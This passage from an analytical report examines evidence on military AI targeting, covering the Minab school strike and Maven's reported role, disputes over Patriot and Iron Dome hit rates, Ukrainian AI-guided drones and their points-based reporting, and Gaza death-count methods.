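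Some selection bias remains. B. agreed to be interviewed partly because he thought that killing so many civilians would help Hamas recruit and endanger Israelis in the long run. An officer who approved of both the software and the bombing policy would have had little reason to call Abraham, and might have described more careful checks in his own unit.

Official speakers are a selected group too. Yoav told his audience about Hamas commanders his system had helped find, but a public lecture is an unlikely place to discuss the people it had wrongly flagged.

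### Risks to sources

Leaking can end in prison or exile. The United States charged Snowden under the Espionage Act in 2013, and he has lived in Russia since. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, gave a journalist documents showing that in one five-month period in Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten people killed by American air strikes were not the intended targets. A judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison in 2021. In Israel, Anat Kamm copied classified documents during her military service and gave them to a *Haaretz* reporter. A court sentenced her to four and a half years in prison in 2011, and the Supreme Court later cut the sentence by a year.

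American law protects some people who report wrongdoing through official channels. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against service members who go to Congress or an inspector general, and other laws similarly protect intelligence staff and employees of defence contractors. None of these laws protects someone who gives classified material to a journalist, and the Espionage Act has no public-interest defence. An officer who knew that a targeting system had a high error rate could lawfully report it, but the investigation and its result might stay secret.

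Newer laws for AI companies add little protection for insiders who report on military AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and that exclusion would cover most military uses.

The danger to sources also makes their evidence harder to judge. An officer's unit, rank and dates of service would help readers assess his account, but an investigator could use the same details to find him. Journalists can still publish how many people support each claim, whether those people worked together, and which documents the reporters saw. Abraham did much of this for the 37,000 names and the civilian limits. If he had done the same for the sample check, outsiders would know whether the 90 per cent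 figure came from someone who had seen the results or from officers who had only heard about them.

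## Reconstructions of single strikes

Investigators who reconstruct a single strike start from the damage instead of the software. They find the site, date the strike with satellite images, identify the weapon and name the dead. They must then trace how the attacker chose the target before they can ask whether AI played a part. Public material is often enough for the early steps, but the last two depend on records that the attacker holds.

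The main example is the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Missiles destroyed it on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Researchers established from open sources that the building was plainly a school and that the missiles were almost certainly American. Nearly everything known about the choice of target comes from anonymous officials. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its own findings as of 26 November.

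### Finding the site and dating the wall

On 8 March Iran's Mehr News Agency released a video of a missile hitting a building. Frankel, reporting for the Associated Press, says the AP located the strike by matching a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in the video to satellite images of the compound next to the school. Smoke was already rising near the school when the missile landed.

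The compound belonged to the naval branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A Reuters investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, and the school was among the buildings hit. One stray missile could not have left a row of hits across a naval base, though President Trump at first blamed an inaccurate Iranian missile.

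Satellite images can show only that a change happened between one picture and the next. Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International found the school building was inside the Guard's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) also found that the watchtowers had been removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. Reuters saw the coloured walls in images from 2018 and matched them to photographs on the school's website. The building had therefore looked like a school for more than seven years before the attack.

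The time of the strike is less certain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts it at about 10:45 a.m., but in Airwars's (2026) incident record, a surviving teacher remembers the first missile at about 11:16. A mother says the school rang her at 11:08 and her husband reached it at 11:20, just as a missile struck. The later time looks more likely, because the first social media reports appeared shortly after 11:30. The school had begun sending children home by the later time, so if US forces had live video of the site, it would have shown parents arriving to collect them.

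### Whose missiles they were

Trevor Ball, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, identified the missile in the video as a Tomahawk, which only the United States is known to have used in this war. Photographs of fragments supported his identification. According to the Open Source Munitions Portal's *Fragments of U.S.-Made Missile Seen in Photos Taken by Iran*, the *New York Times* matched a circuit board and a motor component in these images to Tomahawk remnants photographed in Yemen.

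Each piece of evidence has a weakness. The video shows a missile hitting the naval base, not the school, and the fragments come from Iranian photographs, so outsiders could not check where they were found. Airwars also helps run the munitions archive, so its agreement with the archive is not independent confirmation. But the combined evidence is strong. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike", though he did not accept responsibility.

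The number of missiles that hit the school is still unclear. Airwars counts at least two, and a legal analysis in Just Security describes three strikes. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* could not verify the number.

### Why the death tolls differ

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 108 | Hospital doctors, on the first day | Estimated the bodies they had, and warned that it was probably an undercount |
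| 168 | Iranian state media, within days | An early count, before DNA testing |
| At least 175 | Iranian officials, in March | An early count |
| 156 | The Minab prosecutor, in April | Forensic identification, including DNA tests |
| 157 to 168 | Airwars | 157 names at the lower end |
| 157 | A UN fact-finding mission, in September | The same total as Airwars' minimum |

The explosions tore many bodies apart, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 per cent could not be identified at first. It is easy to count one person twice when remains are in that state, and this probably explains much of the fall from 168 to 156. The prosecutor's total also includes a six-month foetus, which other counts may leave out.

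The lower official figure is more believable because it did not suit the government. Iran's footballers still wore "168" pins at the World Cup after the prosecutor had published the lower figure. Copying has also introduced errors. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers to Iranian state media, although 168 was the total for everyone killed.

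Airwars requires independent support before it accepts a government's list. Its researchers searched dozens of sources for each name, built family trees to link siblings and parents, and left two children out of the minimum because only one source named them. They identified 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults. The list is not final. An older passage in the same record gives a minimum of 152, and two pairs of boys have almost identical names, so the count may include one or two children twice. The UN mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children, but it may have relied on the same work.

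These differences show that months of careful work can establish a death toll to within a few names, even though Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out. They don't help determine whether the strike was a mistake.

### How the school came to be a target

According to Airwars, CBS News reported on 9 March that outdated intelligence might have caused the strike. Two days later, the *New York Times* gave a fuller account of the military's preliminary inquiry. People briefed on the inquiry said that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building a military target. Officers are supposed to check such data against newer imagery. The investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

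Later leaks explained part of it. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, adds that reviewers looked at the building several times but nobody updated the database. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late.

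In July three sources told CNN that the software used to develop targets had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Officials disregarded the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's account of the report. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the underlying intelligence. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

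Another safeguard was the no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that staff there knew the list was out of date and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts stopped the work of updating it.

Maven's role became public in October. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), people involved in the review told Bloomberg that military records still described the site as a Guard facility, and that Maven then listed it among its recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site.

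These accounts are consistent, but they may not be independent, because most of the sources seem to describe the same investigation. The analyst's discovery has the best support, since a US official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before. The claim that Maven recommended the site depends mainly on Bloomberg's sources, and a log of what the system displayed that day could confirm or refute it.

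### An AI error, or an old record passed on quickly?

If these leaks are right, Maven recommended the school because a database described it as a naval building. The error would have been the AI's own if the software had labelled a current picture of a playground as a military site, but no public evidence suggests that this happened at Minab.

A model could correctly recognise every building in an accuracy test and still recommend the school, because the mistake was in the record it received. To catch this failure, evaluators would have to plant outdated records among good ones and check whether the software flagged them or its users noticed them.

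In March, officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and blamed a common human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported a similar account from its sources. By October, leaks about the unfinished report mentioned too much reliance on AI. The two explanations are compatible. People left the record uncorrected, and others may then have trusted a list more readily because it came from Maven.

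The Minab strike could have happened without AI, since old records caused similar disasters long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and American bombs killed three people there.

Speed still makes such a mistake more likely to kill somebody. If one target record in 1,000 wrongly describes a civilian building as military, and nobody catches it, a force that strikes 100 targets on the first day has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting at least one such building. With 1,000 targets, roughly the number struck on the first day in Iran, the chance is about 63 per cent, even if the software makes no mistakes of its own. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. If AI simply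 copies existing military tasks, he said, "it can speed up that type of error".

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* puts more of the blame on how the military set up the platform. Planners choose which datasets it uses, and they can have it flag old data and request newer images. On this view, feeding it outdated records would be a failure to configure the AI system properly, not just a clerical error outside it. That fairly describes the system as a whole, but if CNN's sources are right, the warnings did appear, and the weakness was that staff could proceed without acting on them.

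More automation might also have saved the school. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Reuters found the school tagged in a local business listing, so even a crude check of this kind might have caught the mistake.

The role of Claude, the language model built into Maven, is even less clear. *The Decoder* writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The *New York Times* writes that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. Neither publication says that Claude picked out the school.

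### Who made the decision

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation. He is probably right, because commanders make that decision under American doctrine and Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or launched the attack.

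But a person can approve a target without checking it. Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. They would have needed to compare recent satellite photographs with older ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. To judge how much the human decision added, one would need to know what the approving officer saw, whether the officer could tell how old the data was, and how long the officer spent on the decision.

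### The UN's findings and the Pentagon's silence

In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. That standard of proof is lower than "more likely than not". Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that the report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes it harder to dismiss the mission as speaking for Tehran.

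The mission found that two cruise missiles had hit the school. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026), an article on a small partisan site, quotes the mission's conclusions that the school was "clearly identifiable" and that leaving the database out of date "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the mission's report as not credible. Human Rights Watch (2026) had similarly said in March that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Both judgments concern what people failed to check, so they don't depend on whether AI was involved.

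The Pentagon has said much less. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon the same question that month, and asked specifically about Maven.

An American general from outside Central Command led the full investigation. According to lawmakers cited in a CNN report republished by KEYT, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command held on to it. In a letter, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) demanded the complete investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report was still unpublished more than three weeks after the elections.

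After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, by contrast, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. The Minab case may involve more agencies and databases, which could justify some delay, but it is harder to see how that justifies withholding a report that Bloomberg's sources said had been nearly finished for months.

### Al-Rawi and Barisha

A finished reconstruction of a strike may reveal little about the role of AI. The US military accepts that it killed the student Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in its February 2024 strikes in Iraq, but it says it cannot tell whether AI helped to find the target in his case. Outsiders can therefore only estimate the chance that it did. US forces hit about 85 targets in that wave of strikes, but the number that algorithms helped to find is secret. If it was 60, the chance for any one strike would be about 70 per cent, and if it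 was 10, the chance would be about 12 per cent. Airwars was right to put a question mark in the title of its article about al-Rawi, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, because his death is confirmed but the use of AI in the strike is not.

Maven's role in the 2019 attack on a vehicle at Barisha in Syria emerged only in 2026, long after the survivor, Barakat, had given NPR his account. Further study of the wreckage would not have revealed Maven's role, because the damage would look the same whether a person or an algorithm had spotted the vehicle. Any list of AI-assisted strikes compiled before 2026 would have left Barisha out, and other strikes may be missing from such lists for the same reason. A strike can belong on such a list even if the AI made no error. At Barisha, for example, it correctly detected the vehicle.

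### A way of failing, but not a rate

One well-documented case can prove that a particular failure is possible. If the leaks about Minab are accurate, a target record can stay wrong for years after an analyst notices that the site has changed, and then pass through modern targeting software and human approval on the first day of a war. A military that claimed its process made this impossible would be wrong. The case also suggests fixes, such as linking the analysts' tools to the target database or blocking any target whose imagery is several years old.

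The case cannot show how often such mistakes happen. One known mistake in about 13,500 American strikes is a rate of 0.007 per cent, but that would be the true rate only if investigators had examined every other strike and found nothing wrong. Cooper told Congress that he and his staff had spent a weekend reviewing 39 incidents from a *New York Times* article and that only Minab matched an American strike. He may be right about the other 38, but the review covered only incidents that a newspaper had already reported.

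Investigators also tend to choose the deadliest strikes, for good reasons. Suppose that a campaign includes one mistaken strike that kills 150 people and 50 that each kill one or two. If journalists are certain to reconstruct the large one but have a 2 per cent chance of reconstructing each small one, they will publish two reconstructions on average, one of each kind. Readers might conclude that half of all mistaken strikes kill large numbers of people, when the true share is one in 51.

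Reconstructions will uncover wrongly labelled buildings more easily than wrongly identified people, though misidentifying people is the error that matters most for Lavender. A school has a website, painted walls and a class register, so outsiders can prove what it was. A man whom software has wrongly linked to a militant group leaves much less public evidence that he was a civilian. Reconstructions will also miss strikes that AI helped to prevent, because those leave no damage to investigate.

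Databases of AI incidents have the same biases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1492* lists Minab as a strike in which an AI-enabled system was "reportedly implicated". That wording is suitably careful, but a count of such entries would include only strikes that attracted attention.

To estimate the rate of mistakes, investigators would have to choose strikes at random and reconstruct even the unremarkable ones as thoroughly as the Minab strike. If they examined 300 and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1 per cent. There could still be up to about 135 mistakes in 13,500 strikes.

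## Video, debris and damage as checks on hit rates

Fragments at a single site can identify a weapon, as they did at Minab, but estimating a hit rate requires evidence from many attempts, including failures. The best-studied case is the Patriot, an air-defence missile that US forces fired at Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Its computer tracked Scuds and steered interceptors towards them automatically, but it followed fixed rules rather than learning from data. People argued for years about what counted as a success and which attempts had been recorded, and both problems have recurred with AI-guided drones in Ukraine.

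### Patriot's falling success rate

On 15 February 1991, President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon factory that made the missile and declared: "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* (1992) quoted him 19 months later, when the Army had already cut its figure several times. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, put the number of Scuds that Patriot engaged at about 44. As the success rate fell, its meaning changed too:

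| Rate | Who gave it | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| 98 per cent | President Bush, February 1991 | Scuds "intercepted" |
| 96 per cent | The Army, March 1991 | Scuds "successfully intercepted" |
| About 70 per cent | The Patriot project manager, February 1992 | Warheads destroyed, disabled or diverted from protected areas |
| 59 per cent | The Army, April 1992 | Warheads destroyed or turned into duds, plus a few deflected or weakened |
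| 25 per cent | The Army, April 1992 | Warheads destroyed, high-confidence cases only |
| 9 per cent | Congress's auditors, September 1992 | Warheads destroyed, cases with strong evidence only |

The wartime reports relied heavily on the Patriot crews and their computers. A Patriot explodes near its target and sprays it with metal fragments, and the computer logged a "probable kill" if the explosion happened at the target's predicted position. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* explains that the computer would log a probable kill even if the fuse went off at up to six times the distance needed to make a kill likely. At least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots were fired at debris or false targets.

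By early 1992, a Patriot also counted as successful if it pushed a Scud off course. That is reasonable if the warhead would otherwise have hit a city. But Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to increase their range, and most of them broke up on the way down, so it was hard to predict where an untouched one would have landed. *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), Davis's testimony for the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, says the Patriot project manager also ignored damage from fuel tanks and other falling parts. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) describes a supposedly successful interception over Riyadh in which a large piece of the Scud hit an office building, killing one person and injuring scores.

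Israeli analysts counted any explosion on the ground as a failure. Israel's wartime defence minister and chief of staff later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over their country. At the Army's 40 per cent rate, it would have intercepted about six.

The Army also treated a lack of damage on the ground as evidence of a kill. In Saudi Arabia, one engineer spent 24 days examining about a third of the engagements, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris. Some units never searched. If 20 warheads landed and searchers found only 12 craters, the Army's rule would credit Patriot with eight kills even if it had stopped nothing. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged were also duds, so a dud was weak evidence of a hit.

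GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill in about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements, or roughly four Scuds. The strongest evidence was a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or radar data showing a Scud slowing sharply amid debris. Another 16 per cent had weaker support, such as tracking data showing that a Patriot came close. The true success rate could have been higher than 9 per cent, but the Army had not collected the data to establish it. Most crews had run their equipment without recorders, apparently because officials feared they would cause malfunctions.

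### Measuring misses on television footage

In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), George Lewis and Theodore Postol of MIT used television footage, often shot from hotel rooftops, to estimate how far from Scuds the Patriots exploded. They measured the gap between the fireball and the glowing Scud in the first frame that showed a Patriot exploding. The fireball stayed almost still, so it gave them a fixed point even when the camera moved. They compared the gap with the distance the Scud travelled between frames, typically about 70 metres. In one attempt over Riyadh on 26 January 1991, the gap was nine times that distance, or roughly 630 metres. A Patriot had to explode within about 5 to 10 metres of a Scud to have a good chance of destroying it.

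Peter Zimmerman, a physicist then at CSIS, objected that the cameras were too slow. A Scud keeps moving after the Patriot explodes, so by the next frame even a perfect interception can look like an explosion behind the target. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) agreed with the critics. It noted that television cameras recorded 30 frames per second, while cameras at test ranges recorded 120 to 250, and concluded that nobody could rely on the footage to count hits or misses. But GAO interviewed experts and did not do its own technical review of the videos.

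The objection is correct for near misses, but it does not explain the distant ones. The delay can account for at most one frame of movement, so a gap of nine frames still means a miss of at least eight frames of movement, or about 560 metres. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three frames. Viewing the scene at an angle does not undermine the method either. If the explosion was on the Scud's path, the angle shrinks the gap and the movement between frames in the same proportion, and if it was well off the path, the Patriot missed whatever the angle.

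Sullivan and colleagues, who had served on or worked with an American Physical Society panel, reviewed Lewis and Postol's video method and found most of the objections to it weak. They did not remeasure the tapes, and one of the six reviewers doubted that the bright object in the footage was always the warhead. By the reviewers' count, Lewis and Postol had classed 24 of 32 interception attempts as clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Lewis and Postol looked for a warhead emerging from it or a flash on the ground. They found no clear case of a destroyed warhead.

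The most persuasive argument does not require much precision. Lewis and Postol scored 26 to 28 of the 27 to 29 filmed engagements as failures, but the Army's 59 per cent success rate would mean only 18 failures in the whole war. Even if Patriot had succeeded in every unfilmed engagement, its success rate could not have been much above 40 per cent.

A published rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argued that the two researchers' criteria "virtually guarantee" a finding of failure. The criticism is partly fair, since the researchers scored a few engagements as failures only because they saw no sign that the warhead had broken up. But 19 of the failures also had a flash or extensive damage on the ground. That is more than the Army's total of 18, although two Scuds that the Army said Patriot had deflected could erase that margin of one.

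Damage records were also used to check Patriot's success rate. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, told Congress that a Scud warhead could demolish most houses, so the lack of widespread devastation suggested that Patriot was working. Postol compared damage in Israel before and after Patriot arrived and found more damage afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, and the comparison assumes that the Scuds fell on similar neighbourhoods in both periods. Even so, the result was hard to reconcile with a 96 per cent success rate.

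The Army's own studies came from the Patriot programme office and Raytheon, which both had a stake in the result. In 1994 the Physical Society offered to combine the footage with the Army's secret data. The Pentagon declined, saying another review would add little.

### Three ways to score Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, shoots down short-range rockets. Its computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, so the official interception rate covers only rockets that seem to threaten people. Israel claimed 87 per cent in 2012 and 83 per cent in 2014, according to DefenceTalk's *INFORMS study on Iron Dome asks what was its impact*, and later claimed 97 per cent in fighting with Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest*. The accuracy of these figures depends on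 whether the military correctly judged which rockets were threats and which interceptions worked. A rocket that the system wrongly classed as harmless might not count as a failure even if it hit a house.

Postol studied videos of interceptors' smoke trails. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2014, he argued that an interceptor had to meet a rocket almost head-on to destroy the warhead in its nose. The trails showed many interceptors approaching from the side or from behind, and he thought the success rate might be as low as 5 per cent.

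This evidence is weaker than the Patriot footage. The Scuds glowed, so viewers could see both objects, but an incoming rocket is usually invisible and the analyst has to infer its path. An interceptor can also keep turning after its motor burns out and the smoke stops. Postol's estimate assumes that hits from other angles almost never destroy the warhead and that the filmed interceptions were typical.

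Michael Armstrong, an operations researcher at Brock University in Canada, instead estimated Iron Dome's effect from casualties and property damage. In *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*, he found that interceptors and better civil defence each reduced losses slightly in 2012 and substantially in 2014. He concluded that Israel may have overstated the system's performance in 2012. The Strategy Bridge's *Are Israeli Operations Against Gaza Rockets Productive?* reports that only 8 per cent of rockets in 2014 evaded interception and hit valuable targets.

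Armstrong's method assumes that the rockets would have been about as dangerous as in earlier fighting without interceptors, and that he could separate the effect of interceptors from that of sirens and shelters. Property damage helps with that separation because sirens and shelters don't reduce it.

His results fit neither side's account very well. Israel's figures show a slight decline between 2012 and 2014, while his suggest a large improvement. Postol's 5 per cent may be closer to the truth for 2012, but is hard to reconcile with a substantial effect in 2014.

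Outside analysts sometimes reach favourable conclusions. Steve Fetter was one of three physicists whose study of Scud damage supported Postol's doubts about Patriot. Decades later, Fetter and Wright (2025) used videos and press reports to study Iran's 2024 missile attacks on Israel. They estimated that the defences stopped 80 to 85 per cent of the missiles they engaged in April. The defences against ballistic missiles are mostly systems other than Iron Dome.

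### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Pilots steer many of the attack drones in Ukraine by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the connection just before impact. Terminal guidance software locks on to the target and steers the drone for the last part of the flight. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* lists terminal guidance among the narrow, predictable tasks that are easier to automate.

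A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that most units hit their targets with 30 to 50 per cent of such drones, and new pilots with as few as 10 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the official predicted a rate of around 80 per cent with AI. A Breaking Defense article (2025) on research by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS described guided drones as three or four times as likely to hit as remote-controlled ones.

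Such multiples depend on the pilot's starting hit rate. An 80 per cent hit rate would be eight times that of a beginner who hits 10 per cent of targets, but only 1.6 times that of a unit that already hits half. A pilot who already hits more than 25 per cent cannot improve fourfold. The multiples also depend on the target. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot said that he could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without the software. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

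The German company Helsing has faced the most detailed public criticism of its products. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders of Helsing's HX-2 drone after problems in frontline tests (Kutielieva and Balachuk, 2026, *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*). Kyiv Post wrote that, according to a German defence ministry presentation seen by Bloomberg, only 25 per cent of the drones could launch in tests by a Ukrainian regiment. The presentation also noted that about 40 per cent of the delivered HF-1s, an earlier model, were still in Ukraine's stocks. The newspaper *Die Welt* found a Ukrainian document that recorded hits in five of 14 cases, or 36 per cent. Militarnyi's *WELT* says that the failures had mostly technical causes, such as unstable video, and little to do with Russian air defences.

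Helsing disputed Bloomberg's report. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, the company said the HX-2 had scored "very close to or of 100%" in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya, and that it was delivering several hundred drones a month to Ukraine. It called the hit rate of the first flights there encouraging, but said it was too early to judge frontline performance. A German ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had not reviewed or approved the presentation, Espreso reported. By mid-2026 the HX-2 was in frontline use, according to DW.

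Both sides could be quoting real results. If 25 of 100 drones take off and all 25 hit, the hit rate is 100 per cent per flight but 25 per cent per drone. The conditions also differed, because drones tested in Kenya did not face Russian jamming.

The frontline results are also a poor test of the AI. Some of the drones lacked the components for terminal guidance, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, so their failures are little evidence of how well the guidance works. With only 14 cases, five hits are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13 to 65 per cent. This rules out a rate near 100 per cent under those frontline conditions, but it doesn't show that the HX-2 was worse than an ordinary drone.

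### Points for filmed hits

Ukraine keeps a much larger record of its drone strikes. Military Times' *Ukraine says more than 80% of enemy targets now destroyed by drones* (2026) reports 819,737 video-confirmed hits in 2025. The figure is tied to a points scheme that the government launched in late 2024. Kabachynskyi's *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model* describes how units upload video of their strikes, receive points for confirmed hits and spend them on more equipment.

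The video is good evidence that a particular hit took place. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one submission in which the attacking drone's video cuts out and footage from a second drone then shows the soldier's body. But President Zelenskyy's claim that "we clearly record every single hit" could be true even if nobody recorded the misses, and a hit rate depends on both.

Units have little reason to record their misses, because they earn points only for hits they film. In the first months of 2026 they used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias, The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported, so a unit that fails to film a hit gets fewer weapons. The scheme also gives pilots a reason to prefer easy targets or to claim a vehicle that another unit has already wrecked, although reviewers may catch some of those claims.

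Changes in the rewards can alter the record of hits even if accuracy stays the same. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a tank was worth eight points in August 2025, and Cleave (2026) reported that it was worth 40 by January 2026. If recorded tank hits rose in between, drones might have improved, or pilots might have looked for tanks more often. Cleave also reports that Russian casualties and destroyed weaponry rose by 31 per cent from November to December as units competed. Better aim could explain that rise, but so could more launches or better filming.

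The lack of footage of misses could also affect future software. Ukraine uses the verified footage to train AI, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukraine's E-Points System Delivers 181,000 Pieces of Equipment to the Front Line* (2026). Developers who have only footage of successful strikes will find it harder to work out why other strikes fail.

Suppose a unit submits footage of 100 attacks with AI-guided drones, and 80 of them hit. It also launched 100 more drones whose attacks nobody filmed. The hit rate per launch depends on what happened to those:

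| Hits among the 100 unfilmed launches | Hits among all 200 launches | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 90 | 45 per cent |
| 80 | 160 | 80 per cent |
| 100 | 180 | 90 per cent |

The footage alone is compatible with any rate from 40 to 90 per cent. The lower part of the range is more likely, because drones that crash on take-off or lose their signal rarely produce a video worth submitting. But some unfilmed attacks succeed. Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* reports that Helsing told Bloomberg it knew of cases in which its software had destroyed equipment after the video link failed.

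Missing footage can also make AI guidance look more accurate than it is. Suppose the same unit launches 200 ordinary drones, films every attack and hits 80 times. The hit rate on video would be 40 per cent for ordinary drones and 80 per cent for guided ones. But if all the unfilmed guided drones missed, both types hit 80 times in 200 launches, and the software made no difference to the hit rate.

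Units could fix this by logging every drone before take-off and noting whether it has guidance software, and the ministry could award a few points for a complete log. But pilots in combat have little time for such records. After the Gulf War, Sullivan and colleagues suggested assigning technical staff to units with new weapons, where their separate job would be to collect performance data.

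## Counts and surveys of the dead in Gaza

Hit rates measure how often weapons reach their targets, but not who dies. In Gaza, outsiders know far more about the dead than about individual strikes. Researchers broadly agree that the war killed more people than Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded at the time, and that more than half of the dead were women, children or older people. It is much harder to work out how many of the men were fighters, and whether civilians died because the army had picked the wrong men or because commanders accepted the deaths of bystanders.

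### Lists from hospitals and families

Gaza's health ministry counts the bodies that reach hospitals and morgues, and adds deaths that families report through an online survey. By March 2025 it had published seven cumulative lists giving each person's name, age, sex and identity number, according to *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* (Gómez-Ugarte, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The first list named 6,746 people who had died by 26 October 2023, and the seventh named 40,716 who had died by 7 October 2024.

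Michael Spagat, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London who studies war deaths, told DW that the identity numbers make the lists easy to verify. Researchers who compared the lists with obituaries on social media found many names missing but no sign that the ministry had added false ones. This method is better at finding missing names than false ones, because a real death may have no obituary. But Gómez-Ugarte and colleagues cite several studies that also found no systematic inflation.

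The lists miss people whose bodies are still under rubble and whose families have not reported them. They may also include some people Israel did not kill, such as victims of misfired Palestinian rockets. They do not separate fighters from civilians.

The ministry's total passed 73,000 in June 2026, according to AP's *Palestinian death toll in Gaza tops 73,000, officials say* (2026). It reached 74,812 on 5 December, according to *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026) by WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency. Israeli officials long dismissed the ministry's totals, but in January 2026 Israeli media cited senior officers who accepted that about 70,000 Palestinians had died, Reuters (2026) reported. A military spokesman said such reports "do not reflect official data", according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll*.

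### Estimating the deaths on no list

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many deaths are missing from several lists by looking at how far the lists overlap. Suppose that list A has 60 names, list B has 50, and 30 names are on both. List A then contains 30 of the 50 people on list B, or 60 per cent. If the people on list B are typical of all the dead, list A also contains 60 per cent of all deaths, so the total is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. The general formula is:

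total deaths = (names on A × names on B) ÷ names on both

Here that is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two lists contain 80 different people, so about 20 people are on neither.

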